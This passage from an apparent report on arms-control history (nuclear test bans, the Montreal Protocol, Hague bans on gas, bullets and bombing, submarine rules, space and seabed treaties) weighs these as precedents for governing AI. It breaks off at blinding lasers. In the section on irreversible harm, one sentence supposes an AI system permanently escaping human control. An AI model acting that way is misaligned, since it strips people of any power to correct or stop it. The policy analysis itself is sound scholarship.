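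The test ban's stage is more debatable. When governments signed, the visible harm was one death, some cases of radiation sickness, contaminated islands and a measurable dose in children. That is stage 2, but much of the eventual harm was still to come, because cancers take years to appear. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, relying partly on government estimates, puts deaths from fallout-related cancer in the United States alone at about 17,000. In the Marshall Islands, fallout may account for 55% of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and a neighbouring atoll, according to National Cancer Institute figures reproduced by the National Security Archive. Based on figures in *Statistical modeling of trends in infant mortality after atmospheric nuclear weapons testing*, the dose to the world's population from atmospheric testing was about 50 times that from the Chernobyl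 accident. These totals include some tests after 1963. Stage 1 is indefensible, but a strict grader who counted harm already on its way could defend stage 3.

### The comprehensive ban of 1996

Underground tests remained legal for another three decades, though the superpowers agreed in the 1970s to limit their size. Scientists used the time to work on monitoring, the problem the negotiators had failed to solve. Daley notes that an international group of experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions.

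Diplomats negotiated it in Geneva at the Conference on Disarmament, where any member can block a decision. Talks ended there in August 1996 without unanimity, chiefly because India objected. Supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which needed only a majority and adopted it on 10 September, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. (IPPNW is an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons.)

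The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force because 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors when it was negotiated, must ratify it first. This rule was meant to ensure that no important country stayed outside, but it gave each of the 44 a veto. Nine ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

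Even so, testing has almost stopped. India and Pakistan both tested in 1998, and North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device since, most recently in 2017. This pattern fits the sceptical reading of treaties as well as the hopeful one. By 1996 the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests, and its laboratories expected to maintain their weapons with computer models and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. Newcomers with few or no tests had much more to lose from a ban, and the countries that refused it were newcomers. The treaty belongs at stage 2 because its main addition was a ban on underground tests, which had caused limited harm through accidents like Baneberry.

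The restraint looks less secure than it did. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting secret tests, which they deny. The UN's disarmament chief warned that any new test could set off others and start an arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). IPPNW maintains that every signatory is still complying. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an inspection exercise in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). In the same article, the head of the test-ban organisation says he is alarmed by talk of a return to testing. His inspectors can only hold exercises for now, because the treaty gives them no right to inspect a real site until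 it enters into force.

### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays, foams and solvents. They were popular because they neither burn nor poison people, and hardly react with anything. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that this stability was dangerous. CFCs would last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer:

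Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom that entered the first, so the atom can react with ozone again. A single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

| Date | Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | A prediction from chemistry, with no measured loss |
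| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most aerosol sprays | Reviews support the chemistry, but still no clear loss |
| March 1985 | States sign the Vienna Convention, which promises research and cooperation but no cuts | Forecasts of future loss vary widely |
| May 1985 | Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin report the ozone hole | Spring ozone above an Antarctic station has fallen by roughly a third, for disputed reasons |
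| September 1987 | States sign the Montreal Protocol, to halve the use of the main CFCs by 1999 | Many scientists suspect CFCs, and research flights over Antarctica are still under way |
| March 1988 | An international scientific panel reports | The panel blames CFCs for the hole and finds losses over the northern hemisphere too |
| 1990 and 1992 | Governments agree to end CFC use by 2000, then bring the date forward to 1996 for rich countries | Attribution is firm |
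| 2016 | Governments agree to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs | The new chemicals spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

Many accounts present the Montreal Protocol as a triumph of precaution. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, stressed that governments accepted real costs to prevent a danger that science had not yet proved. He also said the negotiators deliberately left the ozone hole out of their discussions because nobody could explain it. The dates support part of his account. Researchers announced about two weeks after the signing that aircraft had found high levels of chlorine compounds exactly where ozone was disappearing.

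However, acting before the cause of damage is known is different from acting before damage occurs. Delegates did not know why the hole had appeared, but they knew about it from the newspapers, even if they avoided mentioning it in meetings. In March 1985, before the news broke, governments could not agree on any cuts. Thirty months later they agreed to halve production. Other things had also changed, including the chemical industry's attitude, so the hole was only part of the reason. Governments made the much stronger decision to stop using CFCs altogether only after scientists had settled the cause. The protocol clearly belongs in stage 2, which requires measured damage but not proof of what caused it.

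The aerosol ban is a better example of early (stage 1) action. American regulators acted on a theory that most scientists found persuasive, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone or shown harm to people. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. But the ban cost little, because pump sprays and other propellants were already available, often at lower cost, and many shoppers had given up CFC sprays before the ban. Most European governments did much less, and by the mid-1980s world CFC production was climbing again. The American regulators had not restricted refrigerators, foams and solvents, where limits would cost more, and those limits came a decade later.

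#### What made the cuts possible

A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm Du Pont made about a quarter. Governments could therefore control the chemicals at a small number of factories, without policing every refrigerator owner. CFCs were also a small part of Du Pont's business. The company had looked for substitutes in the 1970s, then largely stopped around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely. In 1986 it said it could produce substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it publicly supported international limits.

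Companies knew which chemicals were promising substitutes, but had no reason to invest in making them while CFCs stayed cheap and legal. The treaty gave them a reason, which complicates the usual account that a substitute came along and made the treaty easy. It also favored the firms most able to develop replacements, which could expect to charge more for them. Governments had to believe that substitutes were within reach, but didn't have to wait for them to go on sale.

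The trade measures were meant to discourage countries from staying out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. They also agreed to restrict imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Countries that stayed out therefore stood to lose customers and eventually supplies, and the penalty grew as more countries joined. Without these rules, a country could have refused to join and attracted the factories that members were closing. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

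The protocol now covers every member of the United Nations and has eliminated nearly all production of the chemicals it originally controlled. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected new emissions of one CFC, which others traced largely to eastern China, but these soon fell again and the agreement has held. It has also prevented a disaster that had barely begun when governments signed it. Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA estimated in 2009 that about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been destroyed by 2065 if CFC production had kept growing.

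American officials calculated that protecting the ozone layer would benefit the United States far more than it cost, mostly by preventing skin cancers, even if other countries did nothing. A government in that position does not need to trust its rivals. Nuclear weapons were different because each side feared that stopping alone would leave it weaker.

### Weather modification, chemical weapons and landmines

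Three more agreements often appear on lists of successful bans, and all followed some use of the weapon.

The Environmental Modification Convention, agreed in 1976 and opened for signature in 1977, forbids states to manipulate the environment as a weapon. Between 1967 and 1972, the United States had seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail to try to lengthen the monsoon and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. Journalists exposed the programme, and the Senate called for a treaty in 1973. Scharre and Lamberth treat the convention as pre-emptive and trace it to American worries about future technology, but Stage 2 seems the fairest grade because the weapon had already been used in war, though nobody could show that it had done much.

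One can argue for stage 0 instead. The convention covers only techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects", and the cloud seeding in Vietnam may have fallen short of that. No army has a weapon that clearly meets the definition. On that reading, states banned weapons that did not exist while still allowing milder techniques such as cloud seeding. The convention has held, but it has hardly been tested.

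The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a clear case of stage 3. It came after the gas attacks of the First World War and Iraq's use of mustard gas and nerve agents in the 1980s against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens. Iraqi gas killed thousands of people in the town of Halabja in 1988. States had renounced the use of gas in 1925 but kept the right to own it for nearly seventy more years. Members of the convention finished destroying their declared stockpiles in July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of its own. Syria went on using gas after it joined, so the convention has *held with serious violations*.

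States first tried to regulate landmines, then to ban them. A 1980 agreement required armies to mark their minefields and keep mines away from civilians. Many ignored it, and Scharre and Lamberth report that by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries, killing thousands of civilians and injuring tens of thousands. In 1995 only 14 governments supported a complete ban, and the body responsible could act only by consensus, so campaigners and sympathetic governments worked outside it. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa. The treaty belongs at stage 3. Its members later destroyed more than 53 million mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined.

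The mine ban treaty is now losing members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five border Russia, which has laid mines widely in Ukraine. The treaty does not let a member's withdrawal take effect during an armed conflict, so Ukraine, which is at war, declared in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. The treaty does not provide for suspension either. Scharre and Lamberth saw the danger in 2022, when they wrote that many countries may have joined after the Cold War believing they were giving up weapons they no longer used. The governments that left decided they wanted mines once an invasion seemed possible. Most members remain, so the treaty as a whole has *held with serious violations*, but it has lapsed for the countries that came to need mines most.

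### When the first serious harm may be irreversible

A treaty that follows limited harm can still prevent a much larger disaster, as the Montreal Protocol did. With a more dangerous technology, governments might not get similar evidence of harm, or might not have time to act on it.

Some of the harm from both fallout and CFCs was already irreversible when governments acted. Strontium-90 takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity, and some CFCs last about a century in the air, so the ozone layer is still recovering. But the harm built up gradually, roughly in proportion to the number of explosions or the amount of chemicals released, so governments could see it early and prevent most of it by stopping the tests and emissions. They also remained able to act throughout those years, an ability they might lose if an AI system permanently escaped human control.

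There may also be no visible harm to warn governments before they try to control a future technology, as a history of early nuclear diplomacy excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out.

Even clear warnings took years to have an effect. More than nine years passed between Castle Bravo and the 1963 treaty, and atmospheric testing peaked during that time. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and rich countries took another nine years to end most CFC production. A technology that changes substantially within a year or two would leave much less time to negotiate.

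One can separate these issues with a simple formula. Let *w* be the chance that a technology causes limited harm early enough for governments to act on it, *a* the chance that they restrain it after such a warning, and *b* the chance that they restrain it without one. The overall chance of timely restraint is

*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*.

The 1963 treaty and the Montreal Protocol are evidence only about *a*, the chance of restraint after a timely warning. If, for illustration, *a* is 60% and the chance of restraint without such a warning (*b*) is 10%, then the overall chance of restraint is 35% when the chance of a timely warning (*w*) is 50%, and 15% when *w* is 10%. The history of testing and ozone doesn't settle which value of *w* is right. For someone who expects no warning, only *b* matters, and the ban on aerosol sprays is the step described here that bears on it most clearly.

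## Gas, air bombing and submarines: do early bans survive war?

Between 1868 and 1907, governments several times banned a weapon before it had done much harm, which is what advocates of AI treaties now hope for. They renounced gas shells before any army had a useful one, and renounced dropping bombs from the air four years before the first aeroplane flew. Within about a month of the start of the First World War, French soldiers were throwing gas grenades and a German airship had bombed a city. Lists of precedents for AI usually omit these failures. But bans on two kinds of bullet from the same period largely held, and after governments banned gas again in 1925, the major powers hardly used it against one another in the Second World War.

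### Exploding and expanding bullets

In 1863 the Russian army developed a rifle bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, for blowing up ammunition wagons. Four years later the Russians modified it to explode on soft targets too, which meant it would burst inside a soldier's body. In 1868 Tsar Alexander II proposed that states give it up. Historians disagree about his motives, according to *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026). He was reportedly concerned for the troops, but his diplomats also feared an expensive arms race.

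At the St Petersburg talks, Prussia wanted to cover new weapons in general, but Britain and France resisted. Britain had the smallest army of the great powers and relied on better technology to compensate. Its delegation argued that nobody could sensibly regulate inventions that did not exist yet. The sixteen states agreed only to ban explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, a limit meant to separate rifle bullets from artillery shells. The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, as published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, applied only in wars among the parties and lapsed if an outside state joined either side. European armies therefore remained free to fire exploding bullets at most of the people they fought in their colonies.

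Armies now routinely violate the literal terms of this rule by using tracer bullets, small grenades and explosive anti-vehicle machine-gun rounds that weigh less than 400 grams. But as Scharre and Lamberth point out, their makers do not intend them to explode inside a person, and armies have not commonly used bullets that do. The ban has held in that sense, and armies gave up little by following it, because an ordinary bullet is usually enough to disable a soldier.

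Expanding bullets have a soft or hollow tip that flattens inside the body and tears a wider wound. Britain used them in India and Sudan in the 1890s, and people called them "dum-dums" after the Bengal arsenal that first made them. At the first Hague Peace Conference in 1899, the British delegate, John Ardagh, argued that smaller modern bullets would not stop a determined attacker in a colonial war. The conference banned expanding bullets anyway, and Britain accepted the ban in 1907. *Humanitarian bullets and man-killers* (Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth) attributes the ban largely to a media spectacle about the wounds.

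The 1899 ban on expanding bullets has survived two world wars. *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning Expanding Bullets* (2011) reports that many states have kept to it and that no violation has been proven, although some have been alleged. *When is a bullet too deadly to use* (Abbenhuis, 2026) describes how hunters and police forces took up expanding bullets soon after 1899. Police prefer them because they stop a person more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. Armies therefore gave up something useful, but they gave up little, since they kept their rifles and, as Trobec notes, the ban does not cover bullets that cause equally severe wounds by other means.

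### Gas shells and the road to Ypres

The Hague conference also dealt with gas shells, which were still untried. The parties promised not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases", in the words of the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*. This wording did not cover gas released from a container on the ground, or arguably a shell that scattered shrapnel as well as gas.

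Germany, France, Russia and Austria-Hungary all ratified the declaration in 1900, and Britain joined in 1907, according to the official list of parties in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*. The declaration therefore bound all the great powers at war in Europe in 1914, though the United States never joined.

The first attempts to use gas were so ineffective that they caused little alarm. French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, but the gas dispersed in the open air. In October, German forces fired 3,000 projectiles containing a chemical irritant at British troops, with no effect. In January 1915 they fired 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians, but the gas turned to liquid in the cold.

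On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, Belgium, German soldiers released 170 tons of chlorine from 5,730 cylinders, and the wind carried it towards the French and British lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French troops. When Britain and France protested, Germany answered that the 1899 Hague declaration covered only projectiles. This was true of the cylinders, but Germany had already used gas shells twice. The Hague regulations on land warfare also prohibited poison in general. *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899*, on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu, traces that rule to older custom.

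Better drafting would therefore probably not have prevented the attack. Both sides were desperate to break the stalemate in the trenches, and nobody yet knew whether gas could do it. Germany also feared that France would use gas first, and mistaken American newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have strengthened that fear. Britain retaliated with chlorine at the Battle of Loos a few months later, and the wind blew it back over British soldiers. Soon both sides were firing gas from artillery and had stopped pretending to observe the declaration.

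By the end of the war the armies had fired 66 million gas shells. Scharre and Lamberth estimate that gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead. The share was this low because masks protected most soldiers who had them. Commanders learned only by using gas that it was much less decisive than they had hoped in 1915.

### Bombing from the air

The third Hague declaration of 1899 prohibited dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature" for five years. Delegates limited the ban because they did not know how aircraft would develop and wanted to revisit the question. Ardagh thought bombing from the air might be humane, because an accurate attack could end a siege before the inhabitants starved.

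The ban expired on 4 September 1905. By the time a second conference met in 1907, aircraft had improved and the great powers had become more cautious about giving them up, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. Diplomats drafted a renewal to last until a third peace conference, which never took place, so the renewed ban is formally still in force. But Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it, and Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan are missing from the list of parties in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons*.

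Neither Hague declaration on balloons bound Germany when it bombed the Belgian city of Liège from an airship in 1914. The first had expired, and Germany had never joined the second. Scharre and Lamberth write that the bombing took place despite the Hague prohibitions, but it is an example of states declining to renew a promise once they could see a use for the weapon, more than of a state breaking its promise in war.

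A weaker rule did apply. In 1907 the conference extended an existing ban on attacking undefended towns to cover aircraft by adding the words "by whatever means". The rule suited bombing poorly, because a city far behind the front could contain weapons factories, and almost any large city had some defences. German aircraft and airships made 78 raids on Britain during the war, which killed about 1,400 people and terrified Londoners but did little military damage.

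British air commanders concluded that heavier bombing could break a country's will to fight. Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force, claimed, apparently without evidence, that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its physical effect. The Italian strategist Giulio Douhet predicted that people under bombardment would rise up and demand peace. Britain built long-range bombers partly because of such forecasts, which proved badly wrong.

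Governments also tried to limit bombing. In 1923 negotiators drafted rules that banned bombing to terrorise civilians and required pilots to spare a military target if they could not hit it without bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front, however, pilots could bomb a town if enough troops were concentrated there to justify the danger to its inhabitants. No government adopted these rules. In 1938 the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, unanimously condemned bombing civilians, but it too accepted that military targets were legitimate.

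When war broke out in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the European powers not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany was already bombing Poland and argued that Warsaw was a defended city. Poland could do little to retaliate and bombed Germany only once.

Germany was more careful with Britain, which could hit back. Hitler at first forbade air attacks even on British ships unless Britain attacked first, and later told his air force to concentrate on military targets. Restraint gave way in stages:

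- In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, although Allied newspapers reported 30,000. Britain, which had attacked only ships until then, began bombing oil plants, railways and factories in Germany. Its crews aimed so poorly that they were in effect bombing cities indiscriminately.
- On 24 August several German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake.
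- Britain retaliated by bombing Berlin. Hitler publicly promised to eradicate British cities, and the Blitz, the German bombing campaign against London and other cities, followed.

Scharre and Lamberth attribute this escalation to accident, miscalculation and anger, and doubt that either government suddenly decided that bombing civilians would help it win. The stray bombers explain the timing, but the limit was likely to fail soon anyway. It depended on crews hitting a factory at night without hitting the houses around it, and Britain had spent years preparing for a bombing campaign.

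### Submarines

Russia proposed banning submarines at the 1899 conference, and the delegates voted the idea down. Many of them thought submarines had too short a range to do more than guard coasts, and would mostly help countries that couldn't afford a large navy. None of them foresaw how important submarines would become in attacking trade.

That left submarines subject to the rules for surface warships. A warship could sink another warship without warning, but it had to warn a merchant ship, search it for war supplies and make sure the crew was safe before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main advantage and became very easy to sink. It also had no room for another ship's crew.

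German submarines mostly followed the rules at first. Then, in November 1914, Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, in effect blockading Germany. The following February, Germany announced that it would sink merchant ships around Britain without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused, pointing out that submarines could not follow the traditional rules in practice.

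British policy was partly responsible for that. Britain had begun arming its merchant ships before the war and told the United States that they would never fire first. But it ordered them to fire on any submarine that seemed to be chasing them, and later to ram submarines on the surface. A German captain who surfaced to give a warning therefore took a serious risk.

In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. US protests persuaded Germany to restrict its submarine attacks for a time, but in January 1917 it announced unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to end the stalemate. The United States declared war on Germany in April.

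At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain, which had suffered most from submarines, proposed abolishing them. France and others refused, saying that the problem was how navies used them. Governments restated the old rules in 1930 and 1936 but did not solve the problems that had made those rules fail in the First World War.

On the day Britain declared war in September 1939, Hitler ordered German submarines to obey the rules. Britain again armed its merchant ships, which could now also radio a submarine's position to the British navy. Within weeks Germany allowed its captains to attack without warning any ship that used its radio when stopped or sailed without lights near Britain. The American government had described such attacks on trade as incompatible with humanity in 1915, but the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl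 Harbor in December 1941.

### Why armies held back gas in the Second World War

The first postwar attempt to ban gas was part of a treaty signed at Washington in 1922, which never took effect because France did not ratify it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 repeated the prohibition and added bacteriological weapons. It banned only the use of these weapons, and many states declared that they would not be bound if an enemy used gas first, so in effect they promised only not to use it first.

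In 1939 all the major powers had chemical weapons. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each came to stockpile tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, and Germany also developed nerve agents. Yet apart from a few isolated incidents in Poland, none of these countries used gas significantly on the battlefield. Germany's restraint did not come from any moral objection to gas, since it murdered huge numbers of people in gas chambers during the Holocaust.

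Three explanations compete: law, fear of retaliation, and the limited usefulness of gas. Comparing several wars helps to separate the first two.

| War | Did a treaty against gas bind both sides? | Could the other side reply in kind? | Did the first side use gas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany against Britain and France, 1915 | Yes | After some months | Yes |
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes | No | Yes |
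| Japan against China, from 1937 | Yes, for gas shells | No | Yes |
| Germany against Britain, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States against Japan, 1941–45 | No | Yes, but only weakly by 1945 | No |

Legal commitments were a poor guide to restraint in this comparison. Ethiopia joined the 1899 declaration on gas shells in August 1935. Italy, which was also a party to the declaration and had ratified the Geneva Protocol, invaded Ethiopia shortly afterwards and attacked it with mustard gas. The United States and Japan had signed the protocol but did not ratify it until the 1970s, and the United States had never joined the 1899 declaration. Britain was a party to both agreements but planned to use gas if Germany invaded.

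Fear of retaliation fits the evidence better, because Italy and Japan used gas against countries that had none, as Egypt did in Yemen in the 1960s. The American case is less clear. By 1945 Japan could have done little to retaliate, and American planners considered using gas in an invasion of Japan, but Japan surrendered first. Roosevelt had promised publicly in 1943 that the United States would not use gas unless an enemy did, so the stigma against gas, or his own dislike of it, may have mattered too.

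Scharre and Lamberth attribute the restraint mainly to gas's limited usefulness. By 1939 governments knew that gas would not decide a battle between well-equipped armies, which nobody had known in 1915. But gas still had some value. Scharre and Lamberth observe that even the threat of it slows an enemy and forces soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and aim. Italy and Japan evidently thought it worth using. The most likely explanation is that gas offered too small an advantage between well-armed enemies to be worth the retaliation.

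Britain and Germany both dreaded retaliation against their cities, however, and still bombed each other's. To explain why gas was different, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies who cannot negotiate need a limit both sides will recognise, and "no gas" is much simpler than any rule allowing some gas in some places. Leaders could also keep gas in central stores, so a lost crew could not start a gas war by accident. The protocol probably helped by drawing a clear line, though its legal force was not the main reason governments observed it.

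This episode counts against Gray's claim that arms control is impossible when states need it most, because Germany and its enemies kept to a limit that benefited them all while fighting a total war. A follower of Gray could reply that they gave up a weapon of modest value, and the evidence supports that too.

### What went wrong with the rules that failed

| Restraint | Stage of harm when agreed | Outcome |
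|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets, 1868 | 1 | Held for bullets meant to burst inside people |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | 2 | Held |
| Gas shells, 1899 | 0 | Broke down |
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | 1 | Lapsed in 1905 |
| Bombing of undefended towns, 1907 | 1 | Broke down |
| Use of gas and bacteriological weapons, 1925 | 3 | Held with serious violations |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1930 and 1936 | 3 | Broke down |

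Two of these grades are debatable. A British officer had been firing exploding bullets since 1863 to judge distances in mountains, and noted their "strong moral effect" on an enemy, so they may already have hurt people by 1868. The ban on expanding bullets would move to stage 1 if one counted only wars between the parties, but that would ignore the people British troops had shot in India and Sudan.

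Of the four restraints agreed before the weapons caused harm, only the one on exploding bullets lasted. Governments agreed to the others more easily because in 1899 none of them knew what they were giving up by renouncing gas shells or bombs from balloons. But that also meant they had not yet decided whether they could do without these weapons. They faced that decision later, when aircraft had improved or when an army was stuck in the trenches.

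The rules on bombing and submarines were weak in a different way, because they allowed some uses of a weapon and prohibited others. Governments chose such rules because they wanted to keep the weapons. France would not give up submarines in 1922, so diplomats could only regulate them, and no air power was willing to stop bombing military targets. The weapons' high military value therefore ruled out a simple ban and then gave states a reason to break the more complicated rules.

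The ban on gas worked much better after 1925 than it had in 1915. The new rule was simpler than the one of 1899, but armies had also learned that gas was less useful than they had hoped, so the comparison doesn't show whether simplicity or military value matters more.

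## Space, the seabed and blinding lasers: did states give up anything they wanted?

Pre-emptive bans have done better since 1945 than the Hague declarations did. Between 1959 and 1995, governments agreed to keep weapons out of Antarctica, nuclear bombs out of orbit and off the ocean floor, and lasers built to blind soldiers off the battlefield. All four bans have held so far. Pessimists object that governments gave up only weapons they did not want, which is true of Antarctica and the seabed. Orbital weapons had some appeal, but the Soviet Union found a way to keep part of what it wanted. The laser ban is the optimists' best example because it stopped a weapon the US Army had just ordered.

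### Antarctica and the seabed

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 an Argentine party fired a machine gun over the heads of a British team landing at Hope Bay. The US Navy had also sent about 4,700 men there in 1946, partly to practise operating in polar conditions, and the Soviet Union opened its first Antarctic station in 1956.

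Twelve countries, including both superpowers, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. They banned military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent, and froze the territorial dispute without settling it. Each of the twelve could send inspectors to any station at any time. The Soviet Union accepted this while resisting inspections of its own territory in the test ban talks. It had nothing to hide in Antarctica, so inspections there posed little risk.

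Antarctica had almost no military value. Ships could reach most of it for only part of the year, and a missile based there would have been farther from most targets than one in Kansas or Siberia. The Antarctic Treaty did calm a quarrel that might have drawn in troops, but no government is known to have had serious plans for weapons there.

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor more than 12 miles from the coast. The Soviet Union had proposed banning every military use of the seabed. The United States refused, because it tracked Soviet submarines with microphones fixed to the ocean floor. The two sides then agreed to ban only weapons that neither had deployed.

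They could do so easily because both already had submarines armed with nuclear missiles, which the treaty does not affect. Unlike a missile fixed to the seabed, a submarine can hide by moving and can return to port for repairs. This ban probably changed less than any other described here.

### Bombs in orbit

Early in the space age, both superpowers studied bombs that would circle the Earth until ordered down. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein, 2026), a history of Soviet and Russian plans for war in space, describes the advantages Soviet planners saw in such bombs. (LEO is low Earth orbit, where most satellites fly.) The planners expected an orbital weapon to have unlimited range, arrive sooner than a missile, follow an unpredictable path and attack from two directions at once.

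American planners doubted the value of keeping bombs in orbit. Reaching low orbit means accelerating to about 28,000 kilometres an hour, and the fuel this takes leaves less room for a warhead. To hit a target, the bomb must brake at exactly the right moment, and a small error sends it far off course. It passes near a given city only at certain times, is hard to repair, and can be tracked by an enemy. In September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States had no programme to put such weapons in orbit.

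The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and the moon, and prohibits military bases and weapons tests on the moon. It does not ban conventional weapons in orbit or nuclear missiles that pass through space on their way to a target. States had reason to agree beyond the banned weapons' low military value. Scharre and Lamberth include weapons of mass destruction in space among those that states have tried to control because they could make a crisis more dangerous. Each side had reason to want the other's bombs kept out of orbit, even if it could have found some use for its own.

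Meanwhile the Soviet Union was building a weapon very close to what the treaty prohibited. An ordinary long-range missile would have flown towards the United States in a high arc over the Arctic, which American radars covered. The Fractional Orbital Bombardment System instead put a warhead into low orbit, then fired a small rocket to bring it down before it had completed a circuit. The warhead could fly south over Antarctica and approach the United States from the side the radars did not cover. The launch rocket first flew in 1965, and the Soviet Union deployed the system after signing the treaty.

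The US government accepted the argument that the treaty covered only full orbits. Stein considers the system a violation that President Johnson chose to overlook, because it was too inaccurate to threaten America's nuclear forces and he wanted to preserve the treaty. Either way, Soviet planners kept the unexpected line of attack they wanted and gave up only the option of leaving bombs in orbit for long periods.

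The Soviet Union later gave up the partial-orbit system. In 1972 the superpowers limited the missile defences that the system was designed to evade, and in 1979 the SALT II treaty banned partial-orbit missiles. The United States never ratified SALT II, but in 1983 the Soviet Union dismantled the operational system before anyone used it. By then the weapon had lost much of its purpose. The restraint did not last. China has tested an orbital bombardment system, and in May 2026 Russia tested Sarmat, a missile it intends to be able to send over Antarctica.

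### The reported Russian satellite

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit may now be facing its first serious test. In 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. They linked it to Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in 2022 and that analysts think was testing the effects of radiation. By April 2025 the satellite appeared to be spinning out of control, according to the Taipei Times (2025). That August, Fortune (2025) described the weapon as not yet ready for deployment.

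More alarming reports followed on 23 November 2026. *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026) describes claims in the German media that NATO intelligence expects Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S before the end of the year. Russia supposedly assembled it several years ago and keeps it near Moscow. The Russian embassy in Berlin called the reports propaganda, and the German government would not confirm them. *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* (Cole, 2026) quotes Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear weapons, who does not think there is evidence that Russia is putting anything nuclear in orbit.

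Cotterell (2026) writes in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?* that the launch was still only a possibility on 30 November, and that placing the weapon in orbit would break the treaty even if Russia never detonated it. Proving a violation could be difficult, because the treaty gives other countries no right to inspect a satellite. Gough (2026) reports in *Detecting Atomic Weapons in Space* that researchers have proposed a way to detect a warhead in orbit.

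Russia has more reason to want a nuclear anti-satellite weapon than the Soviet Union had in 1967. Stein explains that Soviet planners needed to destroy only a few American satellites, which they could attack one at a time with conventional weapons. More than 13,000 satellites now fly in low orbit, many of them in commercial networks such as Starlink that also help armies in war. The United States plans to add missile interceptors in space under a programme called Golden Dome. A nuclear explosion could disable many satellites at once by filling their orbits with radiation, as an American test called Starfish Prime did to several in 1962. Russia would lose satellites too, but it is thought to rely on them less.

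The orbital ban has lasted nearly sixty years, but for most of that time the banned weapon was inferior to the alternatives. Its survival is therefore weak evidence of how states behave when a banned weapon can do something no other weapon can.

### The lasers that were nearly ready

A laser too weak to harm the skin much can still destroy a person's sight, because the eye focuses the beam onto the retina. Binoculars and gun sights make the injury worse by concentrating the light further. By 1995, armies had been working for at least twenty years on lasers that exploited this effect, according to Human Rights Watch's investigation *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995).

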